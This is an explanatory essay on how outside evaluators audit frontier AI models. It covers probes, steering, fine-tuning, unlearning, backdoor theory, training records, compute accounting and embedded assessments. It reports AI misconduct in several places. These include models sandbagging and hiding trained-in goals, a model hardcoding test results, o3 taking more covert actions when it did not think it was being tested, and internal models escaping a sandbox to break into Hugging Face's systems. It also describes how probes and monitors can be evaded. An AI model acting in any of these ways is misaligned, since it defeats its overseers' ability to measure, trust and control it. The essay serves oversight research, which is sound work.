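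Oversight requires comparing the model that evaluators tested before release with the one that the public gets. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes a similar comparison, between an anonymous test model and a model that Z.ai released under its own name. Investigators compared the token counts reported for the two models on the same four prompts. The counts differed by exactly 75 on every prompt, which suggests a fixed block of hidden text in front of an otherwise identical input. This is good evidence that the two models share a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. But further training usually leaves the tokeniser unchanged, so a model with different weights could produce the same counts.

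Evaluators could adapt Fang and colleagues' method by recording a model's answers before release and putting the same questions to the public version later. A match would suggest that the company hadn't swapped in a different model, but it would reveal little about safeguards. Fang and colleagues designed their test so that changes in system prompts and serving software wouldn't affect the results, and a company could weaken its filters or refusal training without affecting the model's recall of obscure facts. Evaluators would therefore do better to repeat some of the original safety tests as well, using ordinary accounts and prompts the developer hasn't seen.

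Repeating tests after release can catch accidental changes to a system, but Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider that can recognise or predict an auditor's questions can tune a changed system to answer them as before. Firm proof that the system is unchanged would require hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the configuration that produced it, and only the provider can install that hardware.

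## What activations, weights and fine-tuning add

An evaluator who can only query a model often can't tell whether it scored low because it was sandbagging, or whether it behaved well because it recognised the test. With deeper access, evaluators can look for signs of either inside the model, or change the model and see how its behaviour changes. Several experiments since 2025 have compared these methods with querying. Fine-tuning did very well, while methods that read activations had mixed results and sometimes did worse than well-designed queries.

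### How each method works

To build a probe, evaluators need examples of the feature they want to detect. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, wanted to detect deception, so they told a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character and added a true or false statement. They recorded the activations *h* at one layer and looked for a direction *w* and a constant *b* such that the score

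s = w · h + b

was high for the dishonest examples and low for the honest ones. They then ran the model on real test questions and averaged the score over the tokens of each answer. A high average suggests that the model is processing the question much as it processed the dishonest examples. To decide what counts as high, they compared it with the model's scores in harmless conversations.

Other tools turn activations into something a person can read. A sparse autoencoder splits them into many features, which researchers label by looking at the text that activates each one. An activation verbaliser is a model that describes another model's activations in ordinary sentences. These tools can reveal things nobody thought to build a probe for, but their descriptions may be wrong.

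Steering requires permission to change activations as well as read them. Evaluators need to steer strongly enough to affect the model's behaviour, but not so strongly that it produces nonsense. They also need a control, so Anthropic repeats its steering tests with unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. If such a direction changes the model's behaviour as much as one linked to recognising tests, the change may come simply from disturbing the activations.

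An attack on internal states drops the requirement that the direction mean anything. Evaluators search for any small change *δ* to the activations that makes a harmful answer *y* to a prompt *x* as likely as possible:

maximise log P(y | x, h + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The program uses gradients to choose the direction of each of many small steps, and the limit *ε* keeps the overall change small. A successful attack reveals a weakness, though perhaps one that no written prompt could trigger.

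To fine-tune a model, evaluators supply examples of the task done well, and a program adjusts the weights until the model gives similar answers. They then repeat the original test. If the score jumps after a handful of examples, the model probably had the ability already, because so few examples can't teach a whole subject. A version called LoRA takes less computation because it leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices to add to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical small LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

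| Method | What evaluators must be able to do | Level on Charnock and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Read activations, or have the developer run the probe | AL3 |
| Steering | Change activations | AL3 |
| Attack on internal states | Change activations and use gradients | AL3 |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model on their own examples | AL2 |

Evaluators can do all of this on the developer's servers, without a copy of the weights. Fine-tuning produced the clearest results, and it requires less access than the other three.

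### Drawing out knowledge that training has suppressed

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators can recover knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They applied eight "unlearning" methods, which try to remove such knowledge while keeping the model useful, and saved eight snapshots from each. Adding one model published by other researchers brought the total to 65. They attacked each model with five methods that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with its activations or weights.

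| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Random guessing would score about 25%. An evaluator who relied on prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge, when the model had kept most of it. TAR resisted tampering best, but the resulting model's writing was often not fluent. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for standardising tests of tamper resistance, guards against this kind of false success by measuring a model's general ability after tampering as well as its harmfulness.

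The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a private prompt attack, which the UK's AI Security Institute ran and most of the team hadn't seen, on 60 of them. The fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and a single step recovered more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Some of the training text came from biology papers, so the models may have learned a little new information, but one step is far too little training for that to explain most of the gain.

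Someone with only a chat window would probably have recovered even less than the prompt attacks in this comparison, because two of the five used gradients to choose their words and a third used a score based on token probabilities.

How much these results matter depends on who might misuse the model. A thief with the weights, or a customer who can fine-tune the model freely, could reach the figures in the last column. Someone limited to prompts might not, so fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate for a well-guarded closed model, one that may be much too high. Che and colleagues found that adding tampering results to prompt results improved predictions of the worst prompt attack only modestly, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. All 65 models came from one small base model, and larger models may behave differently.

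### Looking for models that underperform on purpose

Taylor and colleagues, mostly from the AI Security Institute, studied sandbagging through a game. One team prepared five models. Two of them, code-named Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless the input contained a hidden cue. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them behaved oddly in ways that might look suspicious. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

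In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but they couldn't train the models or use gradients. They classified one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and they concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

Transcripts and prompts had misled the investigators. Cedar imitated a weaker model so well that its mistakes looked natural. The investigators expected the right prompt to raise a sandbagger's score sharply, but honest models also improved, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task. They distrusted one honest model because it did worse than they expected for its size, but it was a small model padded to look larger.

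The probes did better, giving Cedar clearly higher deception scores than a trusted reference model on many tests. No other model showed such a consistent rise. But the investigators didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, for several reasons. Double negatives raised the scores of one honest model and of Oak. A second honest model looked deceptive only because the investigators had compared it with too small a set of ordinary conversations. The probes failed altogether on Oak, as the investigators' own checks revealed. The investigators had the access they needed to catch Cedar, but they had no validated way to interpret the scores.

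In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They repeatedly fine-tuned each model on one correct answer to a test question, written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores jumped, and the investigators became 96% confident that it was sandbagging. They still classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time before training Oak on the hacking tasks, the only ones on which it sandbagged, and their confidence that it was sandbagging fell from 93% to 49%. Later analysis found that this training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

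Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. Oak had been hiding only about 13 points on the hacking tasks, so a 35-point gain would have overstated the deception. One honest model gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which kept it under suspicion. This weakness matters less in a test of dangerous capabilities, because the evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can do. A jump in the score can't show whether the model was hiding the ability on purpose, which is a question about its alignment.

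The method requires someone to supply a correct answer. Taylor and colleagues could get one from a stronger model, but evaluators of the world's strongest model can't. Experts could write the answers for many tasks, though perhaps not for the hardest ones, where hidden ability would be most worrying. Training on a different kind of task helped with Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but this wouldn't work on a model that sandbags selectively. Training the models not to refuse requests didn't help.

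The game is also a small sample, with one team of investigators and two sandbaggers built from the same base model. Its rules barred training the models to defeat probes. Because the sandbaggers were trained directly to underperform, they didn't have to reason their way to it. A model that plans to sandbag might reveal the plan in its chain of thought, or resist fine-tuning in ways these models didn't.

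Developers still rely heavily on reading transcripts. To check Claude Mythos 5 for sandbagging, Anthropic had an earlier model grade 2,440 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, and researchers reviewed the nine it flagged as suspicious. They found no worrying sandbagging by the final model, although a helpful-only version sometimes considered holding back on harmful tasks. Mythos 5's written reasoning provides more information for such a check than Cedar's answers did, but Cedar passed a similar check, so a clean result without fine-tuning is fairly weak evidence against sandbagging.

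### Where queries did as well or better

Evaluators may also want to find a hidden goal or bias without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which three of four human teams found a model's concealed objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. The losing team was the only one without the model's weights and training data. This is evidence for deep access, but it doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the data did, and four teams are too few for a firm conclusion.

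Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit to it. The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any described the behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each set-up.

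| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the investigator began, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools required no access to activations. They worked because a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts and collected the answers. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

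Tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. These changes correspond to *d*, the gain in detection in the earlier calculation of when deeper access is justified, so *d* was small at best and sometimes negative.

Results varied widely between cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. It did so in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with a tool that answers questions about activations in words, but in 15 when the model's answers were started for it across many generated prompts. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. No internal tool helped the agent discover this,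 but when the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed that clue.

The internal tools sometimes found the right evidence, but the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering was counterproductive, because steered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

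These results are a good reason to doubt that deeper access automatically produces better audits. But the agent was fairly weak by late 2026 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues think a more capable one might make better use of internal evidence. They also added one tool at a time, so they didn't measure what activations add for an investigator who already has the best prompting tools. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, so querying didn't solve the problem either.

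The results don't favour a basic chat window either. Ordinary chat doesn't let evaluators give the model raw text to complete or write the beginning of its answer. A developer acting on *AuditBench* could start by giving evaluators these two controls and a large allowance of queries, which would cost little compared with access to activations.

Activations may be more useful when evaluators can compare two versions of a model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues (2025), in which an AI agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning. It identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompts. To allow this comparison, the developer has to provide both an earlier snapshot and the final model.

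### Measuring whether a model knows it is being tested

The best evidence that awareness of a test changes behaviour comes from editing a model's written reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports an experiment with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. Researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, then let it continue from there. The rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, which started from a higher rate, inserting such passages reduced covert actions from 24.5% to 18.6%.

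The researchers in this experiment needed to see the raw chain of thought, edit it and have the model continue, which ordinary customers usually can't do. They didn't need activations, so the experiment supports giving evaluators control over the reasoning text at least as much as it supports white-box access.

Evaluators need activations to detect a model's unwritten suspicions that it is being tested. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview discarded conversations that openly mentioned testing. It then applied an activation verbaliser just before each of the model's answers and looked for descriptions such as "a simulated AI safety evaluation". It found some form of awareness in 7.6% of turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. Apollo Research gives the rates as 6.5% for unspoken awareness and 0.8% for awareness the model put into words.

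The rate of unspoken awareness was about 29% when measured by conversation instead of by turn. As a check, Anthropic applied the verbaliser to about 2,700 turns from its own staff's coding sessions and found signs of awareness in seven, or 0.3%. So the tool wasn't flagging everything, although Anthropic warns that false alarms might be more common in real situations with higher stakes. A separate probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

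When Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from recognising tests, misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Steering had little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation, and no steered conversation scored above four out of ten for deception. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* had already included steering tests of this kind.

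With Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic compared several ways of measuring awareness. It combined three probes into one score:

awareness = (1/3) Σᵢ (mᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here *mᵢ* is the highest score on probe *i* among 300 sampled tokens, and *μᵢ* and *σᵢ* are the mean and standard deviation of that score in real use at Anthropic. A result of 2 means the model's activations were, on average, two standard deviations further towards "this is a test" than in real use. Anthropic also used a verbaliser and asked the model afterwards how likely the conversation was to have been artificial.

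The methods disagreed where it mattered most, on the audits built from real coding sessions to make them convincing. According to the probes, the model found these audits about as realistic as actual work, but the verbaliser and the follow-up question both indicated clearly more suspicion. Outside evaluators might therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether these audits had fooled the model, depending on whether they had only the probes or only the verbaliser. Across all audits, the three measures were positively but weakly correlated.

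The follow-up question also distinguished tests from real use, and it requires only an ordinary conversation, so evaluators without access to activations can use it. But asking may create the suspicion it is meant to measure, and a deceptive model could lie.

Steering results were less clear for Mythos 5 than for its predecessor. Only one of three directions had clear effects. It reduced the model's remarks about being tested and increased its misbehaviour, but some arbitrary control directions increased misbehaviour by a comparable amount. If suppressing test awareness raises misbehaviour by five points and a meaningless direction raises it by four, the suppression may account for only one point. In the conversations that changed most, the model often noticed a problem in its reasoning and went ahead anyway.

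During training, Mythos 5 also sometimes represented the idea that a grader would score its work. A monitor that read its reasoning flagged far fewer of these episodes than the verbaliser did, and sparse autoencoders couldn't measure this awareness. Suppressing the awareness mostly changed how the model presented its work, for example by making it less likely to advertise its good conduct.

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, which at least makes its suspicion visible. But Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks that model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

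Apollo Research's advice to assume that models are always aware of being tested is therefore more of a precaution than a finding. The measured rates of awareness are well below 100%, and the changes in behaviour have mostly been modest. However, nearly all these measurements come from a company studying its own models, with tools that give conflicting results. Outside evaluators can't check the measurements without similar access, and that is a better argument for access parity than any single percentage.

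### What full access still can't rule out

The worry that a company could train a model until it passes a probe has some experimental support. Taylor and colleagues cite work in which training taught models to evade detectors that read their activations. However, *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports promising early signs that such detectors hold up under pressure, though it calls for significantly more investment in research.

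In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that under standard cryptographic assumptions a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no feasible test will find. Their proofs for evaluators who can only query a model and for evaluators who can see everything in it hold under very different conditions.

The result for query access covers any machine learning model. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, the kind of code that proves a software update is genuine. Without the secret key, finding such an input is as hard as forging a signature. If the signature offers 128-bit security, a trillion queries would have less than a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of setting off the backdoor. This result doesn't apply to an evaluator who can examine the model's internals, where the part that checks signatures might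 be visible.

The result for full access is much narrower, covering only certain algorithms that learn from random features. These algorithms transform the data in randomly chosen ways and then learn from the transformed version. The trainer follows the agreed algorithm and uses the agreed data, but secretly tampers with the random numbers. Even an evaluator with the architecture, all the weights and all the training data has no feasible way to tell the backdoored model from a clean one.

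Developers don't train frontier language models this way, so the theorem doesn't show that backdoors in those models are undetectable to someone with full access. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through corrupted training data don't have this kind of cryptographic protection. The theorem does rule out a general guarantee that an evaluator who can see every weight will find every backdoor.

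An evaluator may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and other colleagues returned to the problem in 2025 with work on this approach. Fine-tuning similarly removed Cedar's sandbagging, whether or not anyone had noticed it. In the full-access version of the theorem, the trainer can choose only the random numbers. An auditor could block that attack by supplying those numbers or verifying their source, but would need access to the training process before the model exists.

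## What training code, data and access inside the company add

Much of a model's risk depends on how it was trained and on facts about the company that aren't in the model's weights. An evaluator with full white-box access still can't establish what training rewarded, what data was used, whether the company has other models, or what its staff let this one do. To answer these questions, evaluators need the company's records and its employees' knowledge, and in 2026 they began working inside the companies to get both.

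### What training rewarded

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in practice environments, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a grader gives full marks to any program that prints the right answers, the model scores as well by copying the answers as by solving the problem. Someone testing the finished model might catch it cheating, but couldn't tell whether it had learned to cheat from one broken environment or from hundreds. The reward code and the transcripts of training attempts, called rollouts, would help to show which. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains that this matters because a company can fix one faulty dataset fairly easily, but not a general pressure spread across hundreds of environments.

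Companies also make mistakes with rewards. GovAI cites Anthropic's disclosure that a configuration error made rewards depend partly on a model's written reasoning in 8% of training episodes. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that scores well, so evaluators have less reason to trust its chain of thought. They couldn't have worked out the 8% figure from the finished model, even by reading its reasoning.

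Training records would also help if a model learned to hide its goals. Apollo Research argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and evaluators can't follow its reasoning. Both conditions may not hold until late in training, in which case an earlier snapshot could reveal what the finished model conceals. GovAI reports that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 expressed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of its training. Snapshots would let an outsider see such a change, and the training data used between two neighbouring snapshots might explain it. Apollo Research suggests starting with small slices of data like this. It says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in practice to test the idea on.

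A developer could share everything about the final training run and still mislead by leaving out what came before it. Suppose staff notice alarming reasoning in a model, go back to an earlier snapshot, and add examples with more pleasant reasoning. This may be a sensible repair, but if they do it many times, they come close to training the model to hide its reasoning, and the final dataset won't show how often they tried. Apollo Research therefore wants developers to log each intervention and what prompted it. It expects developers to have an incentive to understate how often they intervene, and concedes that nobody yet knows how much intervention is too much.

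Evaluators can rarely inspect every environment, so it also matters who picks the sample. As with test prompts, if 1% of environments reward bad behaviour, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the developer picks the 300, that figure no longer holds, even if every environment it hands over is genuine.

### What data went in

Suppose a company says it filtered virology papers out of its training data, and its model does badly on virology questions. The filter may have worked, or the model may have been trained on the papers and learned to refuse or underperform. Fine-tuning could help evaluators tell which happened, but they would learn more from the code that collects and filters the data and the record of what it removed. They could also search the final dataset for papers the filter missed.

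Public descriptions of training data are usually too general for this. OpenAI wrote that it had trained o3 and o4-mini on public internet data, data from partners, and information from users and trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of developers' openness, gives the company a zero on disclosure of how it acquired the data. Any company could truthfully write a description this general and still leave out, for example, that many of the later training examples came from an older model with a known flaw.

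### Whether other models exist

A model's weights contain no list of the company's other models. The best evidence about those is compute accounting, in which an auditor estimates how much computing the company could have done and subtracts what its records explain. The total is roughly

C = N × F × u × t

where *N* is the number of chips, *F* is the number of operations each can perform per second, *u* is the share of that speed they reach in practice, and *t* is the time in seconds. A company with 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for a year, could carry out about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If its job records explain 97% of this, the missing 3% is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the amount of training computation above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

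A gap of this size may only reflect bad bookkeeping. GovAI notes that METR compared several developers and found that they vary in how thoroughly they track internal computing use. A company could also hide a run by leaving a rented cluster out of the accounts, so auditors would want cloud invoices and chip purchase records as well as job logs. They would still have to check what the logged jobs were, since someone could label a training run as customer traffic.

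Compute accounts are much less useful for finding variants of a known model. If engineers used 0.01% of the year's computing to remove a model's refusals, that run would be 1/300 the size of the gap in this example. To learn about such variants, evaluators need to see the company's register of models and its access records, and to talk with the people who use the variants.

### How the company uses the model

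Agent logs record what a model did for the company's staff, and permission records show what else it could have done. Staff can explain which rules they follow in practice and which they work around. A company could give an accurate account of its typical agent and omit the exceptions that carry most of the risk. For example, according to GovAI, Anthropic's internal agents run under various combinations of restrictions, and only some run in sandboxes. An evaluator who saw only the sandboxed agents would misjudge how restricted the agents are overall.

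Staff accounts are useful evidence only if someone asks the right questions. In its October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. But METR (2026) found that a later Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of the model, and METR thought the results were of little use for judging overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed.

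In August 2026, the public version of Anthropic's next report described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This was true but incomplete. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR had access to both versions and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but added that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Non-public data helped METR assess that possibility.

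### Embedded assessments in 2026

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to its employees'. According to GovAI, the first at a frontier developer was METR's three-week pilot test of Anthropic's agent monitoring in March 2026. METR used the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating companies also provided their most capable internal models for the report, with raw chains of thought, and information about how they used AI internally. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

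The second assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when internal models that OpenAI was testing exploited a flaw in their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, investigate on its premises. Their visit lasted six days instead of the planned two.

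According to GovAI, the investigators in this investigation could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, but they estimated that the transcripts lacked around 10% of the agents' activity because software environments had been reset or had ended early. At ten seconds per entry, one person would need more than a year and a half of full-time work to read the message board, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 in API credits. They did get a fuller set of transcripts after pointing out problems with the first, which an evaluator working from a fixed package of files might not have been able to do.

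Both assessments found gaps in how the companies monitored their internal agents, including one at Anthropic that METR considered "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

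The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, beginning in August. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can measure faster progress from benchmark scores, but without internal records they can hardly separate the effect of AI from that of extra staff and chips.

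On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. As quoted by Mowshowitz, the company promised access to resources such as source code, snapshots, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. The scopes differ considerably:

- Apollo Research will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. It will see selected training data and records of interventions during training.
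- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of its monitors.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests and will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that only the company uses.
- Goodfire will analyse model internals to help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

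### What the evaluators can publish

The assessments have grown quickly, from about 15 person-days in METR's first pilot to nearly 140 in its study of Anthropic's research. The rules on publication have changed too. OpenAI's earlier contracts, quoted in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), required testers to submit their work for approval before publishing it. The new agreements mostly replace approval with a right to request redactions. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

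| Assessment | Time | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person, three weeks | METR used some findings in a public report; Anthropic approved non-public details |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Six days on site | METR published findings on the incident |
| METR at Anthropic, August–October | About 2.5 full-time staff, eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had, and whether this affected important evidence |
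| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Six weeks | Editorial control, with redactions of non-public information; no results about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | First of two planned assessments | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
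| Goodfire at OpenAI, from November | Continuing collaboration | Goodfire publishes lessons as the work proceeds |

A right to publish conclusions is less useful if the evidence has to stay private. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to keep its confidential information from speeding up competitors, which is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would help its rivals do the same. METR still published its main conclusions and listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has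 several plausible interpretations.

The restriction on internal-only models is more worrying. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff may study at least one such model but can publish results only about released ones. OpenAI's contracts in 2025 similarly treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. If OpenAI doesn't release its most capable model, the public won't learn what Transluce found. The full report will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will see it.

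Apollo Research faces a different restriction. According to Mowshowitz, it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but also lets it keep an inconvenient account out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

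### What critics say, and how the companies answer

Most criticism of OpenAI's programme compares it with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. She values interviews because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

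OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors get deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, those that matter most for assessing key safety claims. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, and the scopes do cover training records that OpenAI's earlier evaluators seldom saw. But management draws up the list of approved interviewees, which makes the list a poor way to find problems that management doesn't know about. An employee who has noticed one may also hesitate to raise it if the company must hear about the conversation first. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and the questions they will study, but thinks the Goodfire agreement looks much like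 contract work.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to employee-like access, and its critics focus on the evaluator. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's research, apart from free use of the models. This addresses direct financial interests, but not social ties or Anthropic's power to end the arrangement.

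### GovAI's design for a permanent arrangement

GovAI's September paper addresses many of these complaints in advance. It breaks an embedded assessment into decisions about what to examine, how to gather information, when to come, how long to stay, what terms to agree on, what to publish and where to take unresolved concerns. GovAI recommends that evaluators draw on infrastructure, documents and staff, because each can reveal gaps in the others. If a document states that every agent runs in a sandbox, for instance, an evaluator could ask an engineer about exceptions and then test the system.

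GovAI's rule for extra requests is probably its most useful one against developers leaving things out. Evaluators should get any further information they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, and the developer should tell them the reason. In Transluce's pilot, OpenAI decides on each request, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, which would be informative even if every refusal had a good reason.

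GovAI proposes continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. It would accept periodic reviews only as an interim measure. A six-week pilot can describe a company's controls at one point in time, but engineers constantly change agents' tools and permissions, so the description may soon be out of date. Apollo Research expects assessments of training runs to delay releases very little, because evaluators can work while training continues.

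GovAI recommends giving the developer only a narrow right to redact what evaluators publish. Evaluators would keep editorial control and state which redactions matter to their conclusions. The developer would name a senior employee to answer for its response, and would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to government. These steps would make it more likely that someone acts on a warning, though a company could still reject the advice.

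Some of the options that GovAI lists to reassure developers would weaken the results. One is an exit clause that lets a company withdraw from an evaluation before publication. A company would be most tempted to use it when the findings were worst. GovAI also worries that developers who accept voluntary assessments take on legal and reputational risks that those who refuse avoid.

### Could a test of the final model have caught the Hugging Face incident?

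Apollo Research argues that testing final checkpoints "could not have caught" the incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that meaningful outside testing therefore requires embedded evaluators with employee-level access. The first claim is right about the incident itself, because the models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, and even a perfect test just before release would have come too late to prevent that.

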